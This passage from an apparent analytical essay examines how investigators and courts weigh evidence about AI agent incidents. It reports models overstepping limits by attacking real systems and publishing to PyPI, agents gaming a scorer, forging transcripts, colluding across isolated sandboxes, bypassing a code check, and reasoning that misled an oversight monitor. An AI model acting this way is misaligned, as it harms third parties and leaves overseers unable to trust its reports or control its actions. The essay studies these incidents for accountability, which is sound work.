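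The July claim had the kind of gap that the Supreme Court objected to in *Joiner*. The data were sentences the model wrote, the opinion was about what the model believed, and only the model's say-so connected the two. The innocent explanation came first here and closer study weakened it, unlike in the cases listed in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*.

### What the model wrote and answered

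Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet at all. Researchers took the results that the model's commands had returned during the incident and showed them to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only three cases, or 1% of actions. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question in the other 27%. (Three cases are 1% of about 300 actions, and the transcript has more than 1,800, so these percentages probably cover only some of them. A cross-examiner would ask which.)

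Anthropic infers that the context biased the model, and it probably did. But the comparison overstates the bias, because the context included Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. An employee who has been told by her employer that she is working on a replica has good reason to read the same evidence differently. A fairer test would show the copies that statement with each result and leave out only the model's earlier actions and reasoning.

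The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. Later, after the software had condensed the transcript into a summary to save space, the share rose to about 40%. This rise suggests that the wording of a summary can change the model's answers even when the evidence stays the same.

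The model's answers also changed with the supposed audience. Acknowledgements of harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described their question as a private note. When the model admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed, but the contradiction doesn't show which answer was honest, or that the model had a settled belief to report.

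The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar reasoning after an incident in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real programmer's project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked the model whether that programmer was real. It often argued that the programmer must be simulated because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the programmer was simulated. Carelessness should produce mistakes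 in both directions, so the one-sided pattern is better evidence of bias than the mistakes alone. However, a model that had sincerely started from the wrong assumption might also make one-sided mistakes.

Written reasoning can also mislead the people and programs that read it. Anthropic ran the PyPI transcript through an AI monitor intended partly to catch unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of actions with the model's reasoning included and about 50% without it. Human investigators who start with the reasoning may make the same mistake. They could adapt PCAST's remedy for fingerprint examiners by writing down what the actions alone suggest before reading the model's explanation.

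### What happened when researchers changed the evidence

In the main resampling experiment, Anthropic's researchers went back to two points before the model had published anything, edited what it had just seen, and re-ran it from there. At the later point, the model was about to settle on its plan. When the edits added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of re-runs, up from 11%. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of re-runs with or without those signs.

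A more explicit edit did change the model's behaviour. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

Together, these results count against the simplest version of each account. If the model was weighing the evidence and made an honest mistake, strong signs that the targets were real should have made it more cautious. The blunt line should have made no difference if the model did not care at all whether they were real. The results fit a model that carried on unless it was practically certain of doing harm, which is close to what Anthropic means by recklessness.

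The line may also have worked partly because it was among the last things the model read. In another experiment, the researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came right before its next action, in 55% when one turn came between them, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

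AISI's results suggest that even plain statements of fact can fail to stop the model. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, adding up to 16 clarifications that the programmer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. With all 16 added, the model continued to attack, or prepare to attack, in all 25 re-runs. It still did so in 3 of 25 re-runs after they added a section telling it not to attack. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. An expert who testified that a plain statement of fact stops this model would be generalising from one wording at one point in one transcript.

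Resampling gave a clearer result in another incident, where Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. In re-runs of the unedited transcript, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was long established made almost no difference (67%). Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and a firmer note from the user reduced it to zero. One would expect this pattern if the model believed the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack.

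Resampling also cast doubt on Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. Anthropic had based this on an internal research model that stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs, so the original outcome may have been luck. Nobody could have learned this from the transcript alone.

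### Unwritten doubt, and a likelihood ratio of 1.4

Anthropic's researchers then searched Mythos 5's activations for doubts it had not written down. They used the template lens (T-lens), a tool that measures how strongly an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a collection of texts. In sentences where the model called the environment simulated without writing words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", the T-lens picked up such words at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

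To see how much this is worth, make a generous assumption: 11.6% is the rate when the model has hidden doubts, and 8.2% is the rate when it has none. One position with the signal then has a likelihood ratio of

11.6 / 8.2 ≈ 1.41.

Someone who had thought hidden doubt as likely as not would start with odds of 1 to 1 and move to 1.41 to 1, which is a probability of

1.41 / (1 + 1.41) ≈ 59%.

The corresponding ratio in the STRmix case was 49 million.

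An expert might reply that the transcript contains many positions, and that their ratios multiply. Anthropic gives the percentages but not the number of positions, so suppose there were 1,000. At the observed rate, 116 would show the signal, and each would favour hidden doubt. The other 884 would each count slightly against it. Multiplying them all gives

(11.6 / 8.2)¹¹⁶ × (88.4 / 91.8)⁸⁸⁴ ≈ 970,

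which would turn even odds into 99.9%.

That calculation treats every position as a separate piece of evidence, and they are not separate. Neighbouring positions belong to the same sentence, and the activation at each one draws on the text before it, so a single cause can produce the signal at many positions at once. Multiplying their ratios is like counting a witness again each time she repeats herself. A standard correction estimates how many independent observations *n* correlated ones are worth:

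effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where *m* is the number of positions in a sentence and *r* is the correlation between them. With 25 positions per sentence and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 positions are worth about 77. The combined ratio falls from 970 to roughly 970 raised to the power 0.077, or 1.7, and the probability from 99.9% to 63%. Even this treats the sentences as independent, although they all come from one transcript.

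The generous assumption may also be wrong. Whether an environment is real is uncertain, and writing about any uncertain subject may activate words like "perhaps" regardless of what the writer thinks. If the control sentences were about settled facts, the difference could come from the subject. The opposing side should therefore ask how Anthropic matched the control sentences.

### "Real" in the NLA descriptions

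The researchers also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), whose descriptions can be false even when their scores are good. The model had explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions contained signs that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained neither the word "real" nor any questioning of the simulation. For example, when the model wrote about a simulated payment page, the NLA described a real page that had just loaded.

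Anthropic checked the surrounding text but reports no control for the rate itself. If the NLA produces the same signal 5% of the time when the model has no doubts, the likelihood ratio is about 3.8, which raises a 50% prior probability that the model had doubts to 79%. If the NLA does so 15% of the time, the probability rises only to 56%. Some of the descriptions can also be read innocently, because "a real payment page" can mean a page that works, and a good simulation has those too. Anthropic could estimate the background rate by running the NLA on exercises in a sealed environment, where the model is right to call everything simulated. It had already built simulated versions of the incident for other tests.

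Anthropic also used the NLA to examine the model's answers to the follow-up questions. Among 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, it found a stable sign of rationalisation in 103 (4%). "Stable" meant that in at least three of five NLA runs, at least ten tokens of the answer carried the signal. This rule filters out descriptions that change from one run to the next, but not a mistake that the NLA makes every time.

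Anthropic itself offers a benign reading of this result. The model's answers contained an argument that the environment was simulated, and the model would probably have continued the task, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text of the answers.

Anthropic reports a comparison group for the rationalisation signal in the internal research model, but not in Mythos 5. In 210 answers, the research model said it would not act against real targets but continued anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated. Ten of these answers showed the signal. The comparison group was answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and chose to stop, and the researchers found no reliable signal there.

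This is the right kind of check, but it may be weak. In 225 answers to the question, the model said it would not proceed against real targets, yet it continued in all but 15. If those 15 were the comparison group, finding no signal means little, because at a rate of 10 in 210 there is a 48% chance of finding none in 15 answers. The comparison also doesn't rule out the benign reading, since a model that stops has no need to write a justification for continuing. A better comparison would use answers in which the model argues just as strongly that it is in a simulation, and is right.

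### Anthropic's ranking and the Daubert factors

Anthropic calls the interpretability results inconclusive on their own, and writes that they "weakly suggest" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and interpretability, whose results depend on how researchers carry them out.

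This order is strange for an assessment that begins by retracting a claim based on written reasoning. PCAST's objection to relying on experience applies here, because people can read a great deal of model reasoning without finding out how often it misled them. Anthropic also writes that it is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as the resampling experiments, because errors by the AI graders that classified the outputs matter less there. This preference for comparisons seems the better guide for a court.

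Applying the *Daubert* factors to this evidence gives roughly the following results.

| Finding | Testing | Error rate | Standards | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model called the internet simulated in its reasoning | Copies judged the same evidence out of context | None for inferring belief | None | Good for what it wrote, poor for what it believed |
| Its answers varied with timing and audience | Researchers varied both | None for inferring belief | None | As above |
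| Signs of reality changed its words but hardly its actions | Direct, and could have failed | None for the method | None for choosing edits | Probably good |
| Uncertainty words at 11.6% of positions against 8.2% | Matched control | Background rate only | None | Doubtful |
| "Real" signal in 44 of 234 actions | No control for the rate | Unknown | None | Disputed |
| Rationalisation signal in 103 of 2,430 answers | Comparison only for another model | Unknown | A counting rule | Disputed |

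All six findings are in much the same position on peer review, because Anthropic published them itself, about its own product. It also released the PyPI transcript, so outsiders can check how it read the model's reasoning, but they can't check its activation analyses. On general acceptance, Anthropic says its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and about what the evidence showed.

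The resampling results are the strongest evidence because they concern behaviour that anyone with the model could try to reproduce. Anthropic treats agreement between the T-lens and the NLAs as meaningful evidence. That agreement has some value, but both tools read activations from the same model, so they are less independent than two separate witnesses.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training and found no single root cause. It examined reinforcement learning as a possible cause. An AI classifier flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. The rate should have risen if training had consistently rewarded such reasoning.

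In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic suggests that extensive training in simulations may incline its models to assume they are in one when unsure. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task, but they describe their evidence as relatively indirect and did not have details of the training. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group reports a retraining experiment that isolates them.

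The most informative evidence concerns exercises that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5's training. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. One practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. The other did not practise on these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider range of such exercises. It averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while the final Mythos 5, trained from the same copy, averaged 4.1.

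Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake, and thinks this probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned compared with more recent models. Retraining from a shared starting point is a good way to test such a claim. But the experiment used a wider set of exercises than the one Anthropic had removed, and an AI grader assigned the scores in 12 simulated scenarios. Several older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale, with averages between about 4.5 and 5.9, so the score does not explain why the most severe of these incidents involved Mythos 5. The experiment supports the claim that more of this training would have reduced biased reasoning, but does not show that the model would have left PyPI alone.

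### METR's investigation

Anthropic has commissioned an independent investigation from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and analyses incidents. The agreement covers an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. As of 23 November 2026, METR had not published a report on the incidents.

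METR has published other work on Anthropic that readers could mistake for the incident report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If Anthropic redacted the incident report in the same way, a court would have METR's conclusions without the means to check them.

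According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also says a thorough investigation of such an incident should examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs encouraged the misbehaviour. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts and interview staff.

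AISI's investigation is the closest thing so far to an outside check, but it concerns a different incident. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on the model's reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify. They also shared and discussed findings with Anthropic while both groups were working, so the two groups' agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

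## What an accident investigator needs to state a probable cause

METR needed Anthropic's agreement to investigate the Mythos 5 incident, whereas federal law requires the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate plane crashes and lets it subpoena evidence. The board regularly explains failures in machines that few people understand, without deciding who is liable. That makes it a useful model for investigating AI incidents outside a lawsuit.

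### How the safety board works

Under 49 U.S.C. 1131, the National Transportation Safety Board must establish the "facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of the accidents it investigates. Under Part 831 of its regulations (49 CFR), an investigation is a fact-finding process with no adverse parties, and its purpose is not to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Manufacturers, operators and others involved can join as "parties" if they supply technical experts, but they may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives. Parties help gather facts and can propose findings, but they do not write the report or decide what it covers. They must also leave the release of information to the board. In April 2018, the board removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash in California because the company had published information the board had not yet checked.

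Staff put the factual evidence in a public docket and draft a report. In major cases, the board, which has up to five members, then meets in public and votes on the findings, the probable cause, any contributing factors and the safety recommendations. A member who disagrees can publish a dissent. The recommendations are not binding, but the Secretary of Transportation must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days. Parties and others with a direct interest can petition the board under part 845 of the regulations to reconsider if they have new evidence or can show that a finding is wrong.

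Neither the statute nor part 831 sets a standard of proof, so members have no rule for whether a cause must seem 51% likely or 90% likely before they vote for it. The board instead conveys its confidence through its wording. In its conclusion about TWA Flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in 1996, the board stated without qualification that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had exploded. It said that it could not determine with certainty what had ignited the vapour, but that a short circuit outside the tank was the most likely source among those it had evaluated.

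The board's probable cause is its conclusion, at the end of an investigation, about why an accident happened. In criminal law, the same term means a level of suspicion that justifies investigating further. Police need it to arrest someone or obtain a search warrant, and the Supreme Court has described it, for searches, as a "fair probability" that they will find evidence of a crime.

### Why weaker evidence can be enough

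When a civil court wrongly blames a defendant, the defendant loses roughly what the plaintiff would lose from the opposite mistake, so it makes sense to ask which side is more likely to be right. With a safety recommendation, an unnecessary fix and a missed one can cause different losses. Suppose the company whose agent deleted its database could spend $20,000 to have a human confirm every deletion, and that losing the database again would cost it $1 million. The confirmation rule is worth adopting if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing another loss. The company can also fix several suspected causes at once, without knowing which was responsible.

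Congress made it easier for the board to state a cause on incomplete evidence by barring its reports from civil suits for damages (49 U.S.C. 1154(b)). Part 835 of the board's regulations similarly limits employees' testimony to the facts they found.

A wrong finding can still do harm. If investigators blame the name of the folder, the company may rename its folders and leave in place an order to free disk space whatever the consequences. It might also stop looking for other causes, when it would probably have kept looking if the investigators had said they didn't know.

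Leaving a cause undetermined can also delay a safety fix. In 1991 a United Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board, and the board could not decide between a fault in the controls and a severe atmospheric disturbance. Three years later a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh and killed 132. The board concluded in 1999 that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder opposite to the pilots' command. In 2001 it revised its report on the first crash to give the same explanation. An earlier answer might have led Boeing to redesign the valve sooner.

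### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board published its conclusions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's logs recorded how its perception system had classified her.

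| Seconds before impact | What the system recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | "Other", an object assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; a one-second delay on emergency action begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and the system sounds an alert and starts to slow the car |

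The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. They had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking, and they relied on the operator to act in an emergency.

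All of this came from logs, video and the system's design. The board did not need to look inside the learned classifier to find out why it had mistaken a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The board also had some counterfactual evidence. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations.

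The board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to deal with their tendency to trust the automation too much, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, but did not mention the classifier anywhere in its statement of probable cause.

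Uber had put the operator in the car because it expected its experimental system to make mistakes. One could object that she was the easiest person to blame, and that a system that recognised pedestrians would have made her distraction harmless, but a new explanation of this particular mistake would not have prevented the next one. The contributing factors mattered more for prevention. The board recommended that regulators review the safety plans of companies testing automated cars, and that Uber finish building a safety management system.

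Investigators of an AI incident can often stop at the same level. In the database case, they could find that the agent had permission to delete live data without confirmation, and recommend removing that permission, even if they didn't know what the agent represented about the database. They need to know more when the right remedy depends on why the agent acted.

### When the remedy depends on the motive

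*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of an AI company that catches its model deleting code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards. The company cannot tell from the deletion alone which remedy is right, because many motives can lead to the same action. The essay calls telling these motives apart "model forensics".

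It defines misalignment as a bad action the model knew was against the user's intent, and a mistake as harm the model did not realise it was causing. The distinction is useful but has no obvious place for the recklessness Anthropic found in Mythos 5. Investigators who must choose between "knew" and "did not realise" may misdescribe a reckless agent, so they should be allowed a third answer.

The study of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model that bypassed a code check instead of fixing the errors, shows how much such an investigation can establish. The researchers first considered whether the model had mistakenly thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them alone when asked about the same situation as an outsider, but it never did. They then tested whether it knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work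 a reviewer would see, expecting a model with something to hide to prefer a narrow review. It did not choose the narrow review more often after bypassing the check. But it might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or known it was doing wrong and still been unwilling to hide it. The study therefore gives much better evidence that the model was lazy than that it didn't know the developer would disapprove.

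*Model Incrimination*, which includes the Kimi case, takes agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence, because nobody knows the true reason for the model's action. Accident investigators work in a similar way, and this seems the best standard available for natural failures. The standard depends on experiments that can fail in different ways. Five experiments that all rely on the same AI grader, or on the model's written reasoning, could agree and all be wrong.

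Investigators also need to be able to reproduce the incident. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a company has to keep at least the full message history and copies of the file system. These records may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, since the services will have changed. The essay suggests having a language model simulate their replies, though that would add another possible source of error.

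### What METR wants investigators to ask

Public reports of AI incidents usually lack this material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning. Without those records, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an agent misunderstood its user or followed instructions hidden in a web page.

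On 28 July 2026, METR published a framework for outside investigations, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, so the framework covers more than the cause of a single event. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

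As The Decoder describes the framework, investigators would first establish what happened:

- which models took part, and under what conditions;
- which safeguards were active;
- how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident;
- whether they tried to deceive people or worked together;
- whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

They would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it. They could run AI classifiers over the training data to count how often similar behaviour had occurred, or retrain the model without parts of the data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but says a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

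The question about planned fixes is especially valuable because it guards against the most damaging kind of wrong finding. A developer that has already announced a remedy has a reason to prefer an explanation that the remedy would address.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

METR soon tried a narrow version. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

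About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages through a software repository, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to steal the exercises' solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The difference affects the remedy, because locking away the solutions would do little to stop agents from trying to trick the scorer.

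METR's account of the conditions is close to a list of contributing factors. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the permitted method. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the repository and to each other. Within hours they worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved success. They did not simply submit the codes, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained them.

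The evidence for motive was mostly the agents' written reasoning. That kind of evidence had misled Anthropic in its first account of Mythos 5, but here the agents' behaviour supports it. They kept working for days after they could produce the codes, which makes little sense if they only wanted answers. But METR could not re-run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. So nobody outside OpenAI could test whether agents with solvable tasks, or with a clear statement about the scorer, would have left Hugging Face alone.

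The records were also incomplete and partly false. METR estimated that its roughly 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false entries, because the agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. All the false entries METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans rather than the scorer.

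The investigators could not read so much text, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A different developer's model would have been better for at least a second reading.

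OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The agreed dates also excluded the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that the report disclosed any removal important to its conclusions.

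Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, criticised these limits. He cited Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way. Kahn called for a regulator that could compel AI companies to hand over evidence. In OpenAI's defence, the company had twice invited the investigators back and given them much more data when they reported gaps. Some of the missing records Kahn complained about had been lost when the agents' software environments reset.

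The comparison with Tempe supports the criticism. If Uber had been able to exclude its safeguards and its oversight of operators from the investigation, the board could not have named most of its contributing factors. METR also acknowledged that it knew while writing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with the power to demand evidence would not have to worry about losing access.

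### Wording for findings

Readers of any investigation need to know how much evidence supports a word like "caused". Neither the safety board nor AI investigators have a fixed scale for this. The following scale would suit findings about an agent's behaviour.

| Wording | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with" | The explanation could account for the event, and others might too | A log, transcript, probe score or NLA description, with the main rival explanations listed |
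| "Suggests" | The evidence fits this explanation better than its rivals | A comparison showing how often the same evidence appears when the explanation is false |
| "Contributed to" | The factor helped bring about this event | Re-runs of the incident in which changing the factor changes the behaviour and random changes do not, if necessary with other causes switched off |
| "Probably caused" | The event would probably not have happened without the factor | Re-runs with everything else in place, in which removing the factor cuts the rate by more than half, and support from a method with different weaknesses |
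| "Caused" | The event would almost certainly not have happened without the factor | The same, but with the rate cut by at least 90% and the result repeated by people outside the developer |

The thresholds in the last two rows come from a short calculation. If the agent deletes the database in a share *p₁* of re-runs with the factor and *p₀* without it, the probability that a given deletion depended on the factor is at least

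(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Suppose the agent deletes the database in 80 of 100 re-runs when the folder is called "test", and in 20 of 100 when it is renamed "production". Ignoring sampling error, the probability that the name "test" caused the deletion is at least (80 − 20)/80, or 75%, so investigators can write "probably caused". If the agent deleted nothing in 100 re-runs with the new name, the true deletion rate under that name could still be about 3%, and the probability would then be about 96%. The calculation holds only if the re-runs closely match the original incident.

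On this scale, the uncertainty words in Mythos 5's activations are "consistent with" hidden doubt. The amount of work "contributed to" Kimi's shortcuts, because the model took fewer when there were fewer errors to fix. METR's evidence "suggests" that impossible tasks led to the Hugging Face attack, since the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had such tasks. Using a stronger word would require re-running the main model.

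Several factors can reach the top grade, because an event may not have happened without all of them. Investigators then have to choose which to emphasise, and the most useful are those that somebody can change. Investigators can also grade each part of a finding separately, as the board did for TWA Flight 800. A report on the deleted database might read: "The agent's permission to delete live data without confirmation caused the loss. Investigators could not determine with certainty why the agent issued the command, but the folder's name probably caused it to do so."

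## What a court needs to find liability

A report worded like that could end a safety investigation, because it identifies a permission that the company can remove. It would not decide the company's lawsuit, where the company has to show that the developer did something legally wrong and that this wrong caused the loss. If the company itself gave the agent permission to delete live data, the investigators' main finding would help the developer.

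### Three hurdles

The expert's evidence must first be admissible. Under Rule 702, the company must show that her method is more likely than not reliable. The Supreme Court applied the same standard to questions of admissibility generally in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), but Rule 104(a), which governs those questions, does not state it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that this omission caused some of the confusion that led to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702. The committee voted unanimously in May 2026 to propose adding the standard to Rule 104(a).

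The company's evidence as a whole must then be strong enough for a reasonable jury to find in its favour. If it isn't, the judge can end the case before a verdict or overturn the jury's verdict. In *Weisgram v. Marley* (2000), a jury blamed a heater for a fatal house fire after hearing experts who said it was defective. The appeals court held that their testimony was unreliable and that the remaining evidence could not support the verdict. It ordered judgment for the manufacturer instead of a new trial, and the Supreme Court upheld this. A company that relies on a weak interpretability expert at trial may therefore not get a new trial in which to present a better one.

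Finally, the company has to persuade the jury by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its claim is more likely than not to be true. The judge's test for admission sounds similar but concerns whether the method is reliable, not whether the claim is true. A judge might admit a method with a false positive rate of 20%. But if only one such incident in ten involves what the expert claims to have found, a positive result is probably wrong, and a jury with no other evidence should reject the claim.

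Jurors usually apply the standard to each element of a claim separately. Suppose they think it 60% likely that the agent was defective and 60% likely that the defect caused the loss. If the two questions are independent, the probability of both is only 36%, yet the plaintiff wins under the usual instructions. Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether the flaw is in the instructions or in the arithmetic. An expert should therefore say which element her evidence supports.

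### Factual cause

To decide factual cause, a court usually asks whether the loss would have happened if the developer had behaved properly. A developer who behaved properly might still have used the same model. If the wrong was leaving out a confirmation step, the jury has to decide whether that step would have prevented this deletion. A hurried administrator might have clicked "yes" without reading the warning, and evidence about the model's activations can't show whether that would have happened.

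Courts also distinguish between showing that something can cause a type of harm and showing that it did so in a particular case. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court said that plaintiffs relying on statistical studies had to show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The threshold is a doubling because the calculated probability that a suspected cause produced the harm exceeds one half only when the harm is more than twice as common with that cause as without it. Investigators can use the same calculation to choose between "contributed to" and "probably caused".

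The company's claim about the blog post in the training data would fail this test if the post raised the share of models that delete live databases only from 60% to 80%. The folder's name would pass, since the re-runs gave it a probability of at least 75%. Some courts require doubling, while others let an expert argue from details of the individual case that the average understates the probability.

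The 75% also depends on the re-runs matching the incident. A juror who is 70% sure that they match, and gives the explanation no weight otherwise, would put the probability at 52.5%, which is just enough. A juror who is 60% sure would put it at 45%, and the claim would fail. The side relying on re-runs should therefore put much of its effort into proving that they used the same model version, settings and files as the incident.

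If the developer's training and the company's order to free disk space would each have produced the deletion alone, a strict version of this test would count neither as a cause. American courts generally avoid this result by treating both as causes, as they do when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. An experiment that removes the disk-space order to see what the training does by itself can therefore matter in court, even though the database would have been deleted anyway. The jury may then divide responsibility between the developer and the company.

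### Legal cause

A defendant is liable only for harm that was among the risks that made its conduct wrongful. Losing data is an obvious risk of letting an agent delete files without confirmation. If the data loss delayed a customer's payroll, and one of that customer's employees then missed a mortgage payment and lost his home, a court would probably call the loss of the home too remote.

A developer may also argue that someone else's act broke the chain of causation, such as an attacker hiding an instruction in one of the company's files. That argument depends largely on whether the developer should have foreseen such attacks, and the evidence for that is in security research and the developer's own emails. Interpretability evidence is more useful on the earlier question of whether the agent followed the hidden instruction, though re-running the agent without the instruction would be easier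 to explain to a jury.

### Which claims depend on the model's internals

The company may first have to show that it can sue outside its contract. Courts often bar negligence and product-liability claims for purely financial loss, and they disagree about whether lost data count as damaged property. The contract may also cap what the developer owes. The table applies only if the company, or in the last row an author, overcomes these obstacles.

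| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Need for evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | Low: the main evidence is what the developer knew, tested and ignored |
| Design defect | In many states, a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Moderate: low if the alternative is a confirmation step, higher if it is different training |
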